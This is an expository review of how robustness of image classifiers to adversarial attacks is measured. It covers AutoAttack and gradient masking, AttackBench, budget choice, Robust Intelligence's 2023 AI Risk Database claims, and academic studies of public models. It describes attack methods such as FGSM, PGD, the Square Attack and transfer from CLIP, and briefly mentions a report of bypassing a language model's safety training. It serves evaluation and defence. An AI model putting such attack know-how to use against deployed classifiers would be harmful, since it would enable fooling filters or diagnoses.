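k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients intentionally. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Even a slight change to the picture can alter which outputs survive, so the raw scores jump, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. As the table shows, FAB did not fool the network on a single picture, while the Square Attack did better than all the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues recognised the warning sign and ran the Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. Robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench also records an adaptive attack on a different network with the same defence, which left it with 0.16%.

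AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks. RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't measure reliably: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that give random answers, and models that run an optimisation loop for every picture.

Researchers disagree about how much of this work a fixed program can do. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Using only well-known tools, they substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences they tested from leading conferences, although almost all of these had come with an adaptive evaluation. The earlier testers had often reused an attack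 that had broken another defence, without working out what the new one required. The two positions are compatible if AutoAttack is only a first test, and the k-Winners-Take-All result supports that reading. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a May 2026 paper, describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

### Overestimates that remain after AutoAttack

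Several newer entries on RobustBench start with a network that already resists attack and add a component to it. For three of them, the site also lists the original network, which makes it possible to check whether the component helped:

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
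| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

All three components appeared to improve robust accuracy when tested with AutoAttack alone. Under stronger attacks, each network had lower robust accuracy with the component than without it. The components probably hindered AutoAttack more than they protected the classifier.

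The Stable Neural ODE entry replaces part of the network with a block that follows a differential equation towards a stable state. Its robust accuracy of 71.28% would have put it fourth in the ranking. Testers used Auto-PGD to compute adversarial examples on the original network, which lacks this block, and transferred them to the new one. These examples and AutoAttack together lowered the accuracy to 64.20%, which puts the entry 16th. For MeanSparse, the testers used Auto-PGD with the approximate slopes that Athalye and colleagues proposed for rounding and similar steps.

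Most public classifiers have no such defence, and a simple attack is usually enough to make them fail. RobustBench's undefended network, for example, has 0.0% accuracy under attack. A tester should be suspicious if an ordinary public classifier seems to survive, because the attack may have been too weak or the test program may have contained a mistake.

### Faults in the attack programs

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticises three habits in robustness testing. Researchers use different models and metrics, so nobody can compare their results. Software libraries contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Some attacks get far more computation than others, because they restart several times or tune their own settings.

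In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each implementation a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. For every picture, they recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation found. This gave them a best-known curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget for each model.

They score an attack by how close its own curve comes to the best-known one:

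optimality = (R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the best-known curve)

R is the area of a rectangle whose height is the clean accuracy and whose width is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. If clean accuracy is 80% and the curve reaches zero at 10/255, R is 80 × 10 = 800, with the budget counted in steps of 1/255. If the area under the best-known curve is 300 and the area under the attack's curve is 550, the attack scores (800 − 550)/(800 − 300), or 50%.

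On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a popular attack library, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to one default setting, the number of random points from which the attack starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the limit of 2,000 passes before the attack had tried smaller budgets. The gap therefore depends partly on that limit and might shrink if the tester allowed more passes. But a tester who kept the default under such a limit would have overestimated the model's robustness without getting an error message.

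Using the original code isn't always safer. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used the ordinary loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR. Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors, including one that crashes the attack unless every picture is already misclassified after the first step.

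AttackBench publicly ranks attack programs, testing them all on the same models with the same limit on passes. It also keeps the best adversarial example found during the search, whereas many programs return the last one. A tester can choose the program with the highest score for the norm he cares about. But the score is relative to the other attacks compared, and AttackBench covers only gradient attacks, so a high score doesn't mean that an attack will work on a defence that masks gradients.

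### The choice of a single budget

The standard budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 are conventions. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a test at one budget can't describe a classifier's robustness, because one model may lead at a small budget and another at a larger one. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences at ten budgets each. As the budget changed, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

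Some of this movement is expected. Near a budget of zero, the models are ordered by clean accuracy, and at very large budgets all have close to 0% accuracy, so tiny differences decide their places. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of defences that changed places above the standard ℓ∞ budget. For ℓ∞, the order at the standard budget may therefore be a better guide to the order at larger budgets than the shifts in rank suggest.

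A classifier that resists attacks under one norm may still be vulnerable under another. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 13th, 14th and 16th under three other norms. It classified 66.7% of the pictures correctly under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% under an ℓ1 budget of 12. A report that gave only the ℓ∞ figure would omit the network's weakness to other attacks.

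Scionis and colleagues propose measuring the whole curve. They combine attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, in three versions limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per picture. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on the other 13. With the 12,000-pass limit, their curves were at least as close to the best-known ones as AutoAttack's on all 13 models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞.

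They then rank defences by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best real model in the group on every picture. This score doesn't require choosing a budget, but it depends on which other models are in the group and gives weight to budgets that may not matter to a particular operator. Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the curve as well.

The fixed limits can save computation. More searching can only lower a curve, so a tester can reject a new defence after 4,000 passes if its curve is already below that of an established one. If the two curves are close, the tester can continue the same run up to 12,000 passes.

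AutoAttack still has a slight advantage at the standard ℓ∞ budgets. Even with 12,000 passes, the new combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models, and the combination's estimates of robust accuracy averaged 0.2 points higher. The new combination also uses only gradient attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully test defences that mask gradients, so a tester would still need the Square Attack or an adaptive attack for a network like k-Winners-Take-All.

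## The 2023 test of classifiers in public repositories

Researchers had built most of the classifiers in these comparisons to resist attack. People mostly download ordinary models, and in 2023 a company called Robust Intelligence, which sold software for testing AI models, tried to test those in bulk. It put the results on a free website, the AI Risk Database. Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023), the launch announcement of 29 March, reports three findings about image classifiers:

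- 50% of the public image classifiers tested failed 38% of simple transformation tests, such as flipping the picture or changing its contrast.
- 50% of those tested failed 40% of adversarial attacks.
- Three image classifiers with over 250,000 downloads were in the 36th percentile or lower for overall risk score.

The company promoted the 40% figure most. In its press release, reprinted in SalesTechStar's *Robust Intelligence Releases the AI Risk Database to Evaluate Supply Chain Risk*, it used the figure to show how widespread vulnerabilities were and left out the 38% figure.

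### How the company ran the tests

At launch, the database covered models from Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, a collection of models for the PyTorch programming framework. Testing a classifier requires labelled pictures of the kind it is meant to classify, so Robust Intelligence tested only models whose publishers had named a data set that the company could find.

The tests came from the company's own commercial platform and from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the free attack library that also appears in AttackBench. They covered three kinds of risk. Security tests measured how well a model performed on inputs that an attacker had optimised. Operational tests compared its performance on training data and on new data, and checked the effect of small changes such as flips. Fairness tests compared its performance on different groups of people. The company then scored each model by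 comparing its pass rate with those of the other models, which it called "grading on a curve".

The company named HopSkipJump and the Square Attack as examples of the attacks in the security tests. Both are black-box attacks, so the tests seem to have imitated a weaker attacker than a website should expect if it runs a public classifier unchanged.

### What "50% fail 40%" means

The 40% figure is probably a median, meaning that half of the classifiers failed at least 40% of their attack tests and half failed at most 40%. Taken literally, the sentence would mean that exactly half of the classifiers failed exactly 40% of the attacks, which is hardly plausible.

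If the reported failure rate is a median, the 50% comes from the definition of a median, which splits any group in half. If the middle classifier had failed only 4% of its tests, the company could have written that 50% of models fail 4% of attacks. The company's actual sentence therefore doesn't mean that half of the models are unsafe. To say that, the company would have had to decide how many failed tests make a model unsafe for a particular use.

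The 40% is the share of tests that the classifiers failed, not the share of pictures they got wrong. The word "attack" could also mean an attempt to alter one picture, but the company described its scores as pass/fail rates of tests, and a test normally covers many pictures. The failure rate therefore depends on the pass mark as well as on the classifier.

A median also says little about the average. The lowest possible mean occurs if just under half of the classifiers failed no attack tests and the rest failed 40%:

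0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 40% = 20%

The highest occurs if just over half failed 40% and the rest failed every test:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 100% = 70%

Three invented groups of classifiers, each large enough for rounding not to matter, have the same median:

| Failure rates in the group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Almost half at 0%, the rest at 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All at 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Just over half at 40%, the rest at 100% | 40% | 70% |

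A developer could avoid the problem in the first group by choosing one of the many classifiers that passed everything, but no classifier did so in the other two groups. The mean for simple transformations is just as uncertain, since a median of 38% is consistent with any mean from 19% to 69%.

### What the announcement omits

Five missing details would help a reader choose between these possibilities:

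| Missing detail | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Number of image classifiers tested | How far the median could be off by chance |
| Pass marks | How much accuracy a classifier could lose and still pass |
| Perturbation budgets | How large the permitted changes were |
| Query limits | How thoroughly the attacks searched |
| Spread of failure rates | Whether most classifiers were close to 40% |

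A median from a small sample is unreliable. If the company had drawn nine classifiers at random, it could have been about 96% sure only that the repository's median failure rate lay between the second-lowest and second-highest of the nine rates. With 1,000 classifiers, the range would run from roughly the 469th-lowest rate to the 532nd-lowest, which is usually much narrower.

The figure of 170,000 models is the size of the whole database, including language models, so it doesn't give the number of image classifiers tested. The company claimed "comprehensive test results" for all 170,000, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it tested only models whose data sets it could locate. The press release also mentions vulnerabilities in "tens of thousands" of models, but doesn't separate image classifiers from other models.

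The tested classifiers weren't a random sample either. A publisher who names a data set may have trained the model more carefully, or may just have used a standard data set that is easy to find, so it's hard to say which way this skews the result. The median also appears to count each classifier once, regardless of how many people use it. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so the median classifier may well be one that hardly anyone uses.

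#### Pass marks and image transformations

Robust Intelligence's *Image Classification Testing Config* gives some idea of how much the settings could matter. It lists the default settings for eight image transformations on the company's commercial platform, but includes no adversarial attacks. The tests behind the database may have used different settings.

Each of the eight tests uses 200 pictures and has three severity thresholds. The thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for blur, flips and contrast, but start at 0.01 for random noise. If the thresholds refer to lost accuracy and the lowest is the pass mark, a classifier could fail the noise test by getting two more pictures wrong, but would have to get 20 more wrong to fail the blur test. A difference of two pictures could be due to chance.

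A classifier that failed three of eight tests would have a failure rate of 37.5%, which rounds to 38%. That may be a coincidence, because 5 out of 13 also rounds to 38%. But if the company used eight tests, a different result on one test would have changed the median classifier's failure rate to 25% or 50%.

The same transformation can also damage pictures in one data set much more than in another. The default blur averages over a square of 19 by 19 pixels, which covers more than a third of a CIFAR-10 picture but less than 1% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A classifier for small pictures could therefore fail because the blur had destroyed them. Flips can change the correct label. A road sign that points left points right when mirrored, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct, but a test that uses the old label would count this as an error.

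#### Budgets and queries

The results of the attack tests depend even more on the settings. HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, starts from a picture the classifier already mislabels, so it nearly always ends with a mislabeled picture. A tester can count the attack as failed only by limiting the size of the change. Allowing more queries usually brings the picture closer to the original.

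Testers can adjust the attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), so it isn't enough to know that the company used it. According to ART's documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, the program for making adversarial stickers runs for up to 500 steps by default, but the user can change that number and the sticker's size and rotation.

Results from the Square Attack suggest that the company's tests were fairly mild. With Andriushchenko and colleagues' settings, the attack fooled ordinary ImageNet networks on nearly every picture, so an undefended classifier would almost certainly fail such a test. If the median public classifier passed 60% of its attack tests, many of the tests probably allowed smaller changes to the picture or fewer queries, unless the pass marks were very lenient. A determined attacker would then succeed considerably more often than the 40% failure rate suggests.

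This may also explain why the figure for attacks is so close to the 38% for simple transformations. A calculated change normally does far more damage than a random one of the same size. The company may have offset this difference by keeping the attacks small and the transformations large, or by using different pass marks for the two groups of tests. So the two figures don't show that flipping a picture is nearly as damaging as attacking it.

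The announcement also states that half of the language models tested failed 14% of adversarial text transformations, such as deliberate typos and synonyms. This does not show that language models are almost three times as robust as image classifiers, because nobody can say how large a change to a picture corresponds to a typo.

### The three popular classifiers

Robust Intelligence noted that people often choose models by reputation or by the publisher's own performance figures. The results for the three classifiers with over 250,000 downloads suggest that this is unwise and that even popular models may be unsafe, but the evidence is thin.

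About 36% of the models in any large group rank at or below the 36th percentile, however good the group is. If the company had tested eight image classifiers with that many downloads, about three would have ranked that low even if popularity had nothing to do with quality. The same result from only three classifiers would be much more striking. The announcement doesn't name the classifiers or give the number tested. The overall score also combined several kinds of risk, so a classifier could rank low because of its fairness or operational results and still be harder to fool than most.

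A relative score can also change without any change to the model. If the company added many weak models to the database, an existing classifier would move up in the ranking but be just as easy to attack. An operator deciding whether a classifier is good enough for an upload filter needs to know its accuracy under a specified attack, which a percentile doesn't measure.

### A finding from a company that sold tests

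Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform that runs transformation and adversarial tests, the same two kinds that produced the 38% and 40% figures, and a developer worried by those figures would be a likely customer. The platform's tutorial, *RI Image Classification Walkthrough*, follows an invented wildlife foundation that buys the product to test an animal classifier.

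This makes independent checking more important, but it doesn't make the figures false, and it is well established that undefended classifiers tend to fail under attack. The launch announcement includes an endorsement from Beat Buesser, who praised the database's "comprehensive analysis", but he is a maintainer of ART, a library the company had used. The company promised further blog posts with more detail. A search for a later paper on the method, or for published results behind the two medians, found neither, though one may exist.

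### The database after its launch

By August 2023 the database had grown to over 260,000 models, according to Robust Intelligence (2023). The company had begun working on it with the research organisation MITRE and Indiana University. MITRE (2023) announced that an open-source version was available on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and that it planned to host the database alongside ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Neither Robust Intelligence nor MITRE published new robustness figures for image classifiers or said whether the GitHub version included the settings used in the earlier tests.

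The new work was mainly about software flaws. Hyrum Anderson, who helped create the database, told Chickowski for *AI Risk Database Tackles AI Supply Chain Risks*, "We want this to be VirusTotal for AI." VirusTotal is a service that checks files for malicious code. The Indiana researchers added a tool that traces a model back to the code its developers used and checks that code for publicly reported vulnerabilities. The university's Kelley School of Business says that a gift from Robust Intelligence funded the work, and that students collected models from Hugging Face and assessed their source code. Assessing the source code could reveal an outdated software library with a known security hole, but not how easily an attacker could make the classifier return a wrong label.

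Cisco, which makes networking equipment, then bought the company. It completed the purchase on 24 September 2024, according to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). Cisco planned to build the company's technology into its own security products and did not mention the database.

The database was still online at a MITRE address in August 2026 but showed little sign of recent work. On its front page, *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*, MITRE promises continuous updates. The top report, with five votes from users, describes a way to get around the safety training of Falcon-40b-instruct, a language model from 2023. The other reports on the page concern vulnerabilities in code linked to other models and have at most one vote each. None is about an image classifier's resistance to attack. The site also still carries Robust Intelligence's *Privacy Policy*,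 dated 19 April 2023, which gives the company's old web address. An outdated privacy policy doesn't prove that nobody maintains the data, but users shouldn't rely on the promise of continuous updates without checking when someone last tested the model.

### Newer checks on public classifiers

Security companies still scan large numbers of public image classifiers, mostly for dangerous files. Protect AI's *cs198-cvmig / google-vit-base-patch16-224_isic2018* records a February 2025 scan of a classifier whose name suggests that somebody fine-tuned Google's model on skin-lesion pictures. Protect AI rated it "Safe" and listed three kinds of threat: code that runs when a user loads the file, code that runs when the model is in use, and backdoors. Palo Alto Networks' *DunnBC22 / vit-base-patch16-224-in21k_lung_and_colon_cancer* records a similar scan of a cancer classifier in April 2026. Neither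 company reports how the classifier it scanned performs on altered pictures, so a "Safe" rating doesn't mean that an attacker can't change a diagnosis.

Other recent projects measure robustness on models that researchers have selected. *EasyRobust* (2025) is a toolkit for training and testing image models, with benchmarks for both deliberate attacks and ordinary changes such as corruptions. A developer can use it to test a downloaded classifier, but its benchmarks do not cover everything on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether anyone repeated the 2023 test across a whole repository in 2025 or 2026.

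A tester could repeat the 2023 test in a practical amount of computing time. Eddoubi and colleagues spent about 1.2 seconds per picture on a gradient attack against seven detectors at once. At that speed, a tester with one graphics processor could attack 200 pictures for each of 10,000 classifiers in about 28 days. A full AutoAttack run would take longer, but the tester could divide the work among several processors. Finding correctly labelled pictures for 10,000 different tasks would probably be harder. The same problem limited Robust Intelligence to models with a data set it could locate.

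## How public classifiers fare under deliberate attack in academic studies

Academic researchers usually name the models they attacked and state the attack and its budget, so readers can interpret the failure rates. Published rates range from under 5% to 100%, and most of this variation comes from differences between the tests rather than between the classifiers.

### Undefended networks on RobustBench

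The 100% failure rate comes from RobustBench. Its CIFAR-10 ranking includes a WideResNet-28-10 that was not trained to resist attack. The network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0% after AutoAttack, whether the attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The matching ImageNet entry is an ordinary ResNet-50, whose accuracy falls from 76.52% to 0.00% under attack with a budget of 4/255. Croce and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on 5,000 pictures, and the ResNet-50 classified none of them correctly under attack. If these pictures are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that it would classify fewer than 0.06% of similar pictures correctly under the same attack.

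Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to find out which published defences really work, not to survey public classifiers. They include an undefended network only as a baseline, so the two zeros describe just two networks. It's still reasonable to expect the same of most ordinary classifiers, because other researchers have had similar results with different attacks. The Square Attack, which doesn't use the network's weights, fooled three other undefended ImageNet networks on at least 99.7% of pictures, though with a larger budget.

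### A one-step attack on SecurityNet's models

Zhang and colleagues tested many more public models but used a much weaker attack. They built the SecurityNet collection because security researchers mostly attack models they have trained themselves, which are often less accurate than the ones people download. On CIFAR-100, the models that researchers trained for several well-known security papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for SecurityNet's models.

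SecurityNet holds 910 image classifiers with 220 different architectures, trained on 42 data sets. Zhang and colleagues call 665 of them "benchmark models", most of them trained to be as accurate as possible. The other 245 come from security research, mainly on adversarial examples. The researchers gathered the models from software libraries, GitHub, the data-science website Kaggle and published papers, and left out duplicates, broken files and models with extremely low accuracy. The collection is therefore closer to what a careful developer would choose than to a random sample of models on Hugging Face.

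Zhang and colleagues treated evasion attacks as a side topic, noting that other benchmarks already covered them. They ran only FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, as a starting point for later researchers. They used three ℓ∞ limits, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which let each pixel value change by up to about 2.6, 7.7 and 25.5 on the 0–255 scale.

With the largest perturbation budget and full access to the weights, FGSM lowered the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 network, by 49.1 percentage points. ResNet-1202, a far deeper network of the same family, lost only 16.1 points. More accurate networks also tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the correlation between clean accuracy and the damage done by the attack was −0.491, so clean accuracy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in damage between networks. Zhang and colleagues also give ResNet-20's loss as 0.491 in the same paragraph,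 and the matching digits may be a coincidence or a copying error in one of the two numbers.

For the black-box test, Zhang and colleagues computed the changes on a ResNet-18 trained on the same data as the target, then submitted the altered pictures to the target. With a budget of 0.01, accuracy generally fell by less than 5 points. This is the lowest failure rate in any of these studies, and the attack used a surrogate, a single step and the smallest of the three budgets.

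### Why FGSM can't show that large models are safe

Zhang and colleagues write that FGSM becomes ineffective on large models. This does not show that large models are robust, because a model's accuracy under such a simple attack can be much higher than its true robust accuracy.

FGSM's single move can overshoot. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 0.4 above "fox", and moving every colour value 6 steps in FGSM's chosen direction puts "cat" 0.1 below "fox". Beyond that point the slopes change, and at 25 steps "cat" is ahead again by 0.2. FGSM submits only the picture at 25 steps, so the tester records a failed attack. A real attacker would stop at 6 steps or follow the new slopes.

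The RobustBench result shows how much FGSM may overestimate robustness. AutoAttack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy with a budget of 8/255, less than a third of the 0.1 (25.5/255) that Zhang and colleagues allowed. A larger budget can't make a classifier more robust, because it still permits every smaller change. If AutoAttack also fools ResNet-1202 on every picture at 8/255, which seems likely, the network's true robust accuracy at 0.1 is also zero, even though FGSM lowered its accuracy by only 16.1 points.

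Depth itself may have caused the 33-point gap between the two networks. Athalye and colleagues describe very long chains of computation as one cause of gradient masking, though nobody has shown that this happened in ResNet-1202. A tester could check by running PGD with many steps, and then the Square Attack, on both networks. If the gap disappeared, the deeper network would have been harder to attack with FGSM but no more robust.

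Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who invent new attacks should try them on the SecurityNet models that FGSM hardly affects, because success there would show a real improvement over this simple method.

### Model size, training data and crude changes

Larger models did do better in a different kind of test. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models on ImageNet pictures. The models included ResNet, ViT, Swin, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, with training sets of between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. The researchers altered the pictures in six ways:

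- They randomly changed the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness.
- They laid a pattern of circles over the picture, like those some websites use to tell people from bots.
- They laid more varied patterns of coloured polygons over it.
- They cut out the object and placed it on a black or noisy background.
- They added common corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects.
- They replaced the photographs with paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object.

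The researchers computed none of these changes against a particular model and set no limit on their size, so the attack success rates aren't comparable with results from AutoAttack. The rates apply to an attacker who guesses, such as a fraudster who crops or blurs a logo, though only loosely for the last two kinds of change, which can happen without an attacker.

Averaged over the six kinds of change, the attack success rate ranged from 10.3% for the largest DINOv2 model to nearly 50% for the weakest models. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line to the results and found that the average fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training pictures, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. But large models usually have large training sets, so each of these numbers includes some of the other's effect. A joint formula separates them:

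ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training pictures) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights)

In this formula, using ten times as many pictures lowers the rate by less than half a point, while using ten times as many weights lowers it by 12.53 points. Taken literally, the formula means a developer would need about 10²⁷ times as many pictures to get that 12.53-point drop from data alone.

The joint formula probably makes data look less useful than it is. Zimmerli and colleagues also compared two versions of BEiTv2, a model with 86 million weights. The average success rate was 20.1% for the version trained on about 14 million labelled pictures and 25.4% for the one trained on 1.2 million. The formula predicts a difference of only 0.5 points. The comparison holds model size constant, but the larger set also had more varied labels, which may explain part of the difference.

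#### Data quality

The evidence that data quality matters comes mainly from DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million selected pictures. The joint formula predicts an attack success rate of about 20% for a model and training set of that size, but the rate for the largest DINOv2 model was 10.3%. The largest SigLIP models came close to this result, but they were trained on about 155 times as many pictures, taken from the web. Models trained on web pictures also did worse in general. At 100 million training pictures, their attack success rate on the fitted lines was about 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the other models.

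Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of data matters more than volume. That is plausible, but DINOv2 also has its own training method, and the researchers did not train the same model on unselected pictures to see how much of the advantage would disappear. Four versions of CLIP with the same number of weights give a closer comparison:

| Training data | Pictures | Altered saturation | Densest circle pattern | Average over six kinds |
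|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 4.1% | 83.0% | 27.1% |
| MetaCLIP, larger set | 2.5 billion | 3.5% | 77.3% | 24.3% |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 2.2% | 87.7% | 24.0% |
| LAION-2B and COYO-700M | 2 billion | 2.3% | 69.8% | 18.5% |

The last model had the lowest average, although the larger MetaCLIP set contains more pictures. The DFN-2B model was the best of the four against altered saturation and the worst against the circles. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter used on its training data left few pictures of partly hidden objects.

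The averages in the table can hide large differences between changes. For the DFN-2B model, the average of 24.0% includes one change that worked on 2.2% of the pictures and another, the circles, that worked on 87.7%. An attacker would choose the circles and wouldn't need to know exactly which model he was attacking, because the most damaging pattern was usually the same for all models of one family.

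Some of the heavily covered pictures might confuse people too, and those wouldn't count as adversarial examples. Zimmerli and colleagues checked this for one polygon pattern by asking six people to sort pictures into ten classes. Average accuracy stayed above 93% even when the pattern was half opaque. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 99.9% to 26.2% on the same task. The researchers didn't repeat the check with the circles, so it's unclear how many of the 87.7% a person would still have recognised.

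### Image-text and general multimodal models

Users can turn SigLIP or CLIP into a classifier by typing in labels. Zimmerli and colleagues gave CLIP 1,000 descriptions of the form "a photo of a [name]", one for each ImageNet category.

This flexibility doesn't protect the model from an attacker who has the weights. An ordinary network computes the score for each description from the pixels, so the attacker can compute the score's gradient and run PGD, as Eddoubi and colleagues did with three CLIP-based detectors of AI-generated images. Against crude changes, CLIP models did no better than their size and training data would suggest, and most had higher attack success rates than the trend for their amount of training data.

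Public image-text models can also help attackers against other classifiers. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) presents a method that uses CLIP as its only surrogate to produce a single pattern that pushes many pictures towards a label the attacker chooses. The researchers tested it on a ConvNeXt-L, a large ImageNet network trained to resist attacks. The chosen label came first for 5.9% of the pictures and was among the top five for 20.3%. The best of four earlier methods reached 2.6% and 7.6%.

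The 5.9% success rate is for a targeted attack, which had to produce the attacker's chosen label out of 1,000, not just any wrong one. RobustBench lists a robust ConvNeXt-L with almost the same clean accuracy, probably the same network, and AutoAttack changed its label for 25% of the pictures it had initially classified correctly. The attacker in that test had the network's weights, could compute a separate change for each picture and accepted any wrong label.

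There is less evidence on general multimodal models, which can answer questions about a picture in words. Zimmerli and colleagues tested PaliGemma, a public Google model with 2.9 billion weights, but they kept its weights fixed and trained a new final layer to choose among the ImageNet categories. Their test therefore covers the features PaliGemma extracts from a picture, and the results might differ when someone asks it to name the object in words. Qu and colleagues included GPT-4V among the safety filters they tested, but it is a closed commercial model, so an attacker can't compute gradients on it directly.

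An operator who uses a public multimodal model as a classifier should assume that a white-box attack will work. The model has no known property that would hide its gradients, and an attacker can also write a misleading word on the object.

### The study of fine-tuned models

Many operators fine-tune a public model on their own pictures, so a comparison of fine-tuned models would be especially useful to them. John and Behmanush planned one for VGG16, DenseNet, MobileNet, Inception V3, ResNet50 and Xception, but they ran short of computing power and tested only ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. For each network, data set and attack, they report the lowest and highest accuracy over budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, but not which budget produced each.

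The numbers support one general conclusion, that fine-tuned networks remain vulnerable. Three checks suggest that they aren't reliable enough for anything more precise.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey, since no value is more than 0.5 from the middle. The classifier would then give every picture the same label, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, which have ten classes each, can't be much above 10%. Yet the lowest accuracies John and Behmanush report under PGD are 23.20% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and 69.62% for MobileNet on MNIST. Either PGD missed stronger attacks or the budgets use a different scale.

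Weaker attacks also sometimes did more damage than stronger ones. FGSM lowered MobileNet's accuracy on MNIST to 10.22%, far below its accuracy under PGD, which takes many steps and should lower accuracy at least as much. Random noise lowered ResNet50's accuracy on MNIST to 7.31%, compared with 36.94% for FGSM and 31.89% for PGD. Athalye and colleagues list results like these among the signs that a gradient attack isn't working properly.

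The results for small changes are just as strange. ResNet50 classified 92.44% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but at most 51.15% under random noise. That highest accuracy presumably came at the smallest noise limit, 0.001, which is about a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale. Noise that faint should make almost no difference. The test program may have prepared the pictures differently for the clean test and the attacks, in which case the attack didn't cause all of the reported loss of accuracy in any of the results.

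John and Behmanush recommend ResNet50 and MobileNet for different kinds of data. Developers shouldn't rely on that advice until somebody repeats the experiment with fixed budgets and a tested attack program. The results provide no evidence about VGG, Inception or Xception.

### The results side by side

The table below also includes Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack on ResNet-50, because it shows what an attacker can do with many queries but no access to the model's weights.

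| Study | Models | Attack and access | Permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Undefended WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, white-box | 8/255 | 0.0% robust accuracy |
| Croce and colleagues | Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | AutoAttack, white-box | 4/255 | 0.00% robust accuracy |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | Square Attack, up to 10,000 queries | 0.05 (12.75/255) | 100% attack success rate |
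| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, white-box | 0.1 (25.5/255) | 49.1 points lost |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-1202, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, white-box | 0.1 (25.5/255) | 16.1 points lost |
| Zhang and colleagues | SecurityNet models | FGSM on a surrogate | 0.01 (2.55/255) | Generally under 5 points lost |
| Zimmerli and colleagues | 36 models, ImageNet | Fixed changes, no knowledge of the model | No limit | Average attack success rate from 10.3% to almost 50% |
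| *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* | Resistant ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | Transfer from CLIP, chosen label | One reusable pattern | 5.9% attack success rate |
| John and Behmanush | Fine-tuned ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | PGD, white-box | 0.001 to 0.5 | 23.20% lowest accuracy (doubtful) |

Differences in metric explain only a little of the spread. SecurityNet's CIFAR-10 models have clean accuracies of roughly 92% to 97%, so an accuracy loss of 16.1 points means an attack success rate of about 17%, and a loss of 49.1 points means about 52%, both still far from 100%. The metric matters more when one test counts any wrong label and another counts only a chosen one, or when a researcher averages over strong and weak changes.

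Attack strength makes the largest difference among the white-box results. ResNet-1202 still classified more than three quarters of its pictures correctly under FGSM, while a comparable undefended network classified none correctly under AutoAttack, which had a smaller budget. Shortcuts can also weaken a good attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which tested 36 architectures, saved computation by running one attack only at 5/255 and trimming the changes to fit smaller budgets. An attacker who searched again at each budget could do better, so results obtained this way may overstate robustness.

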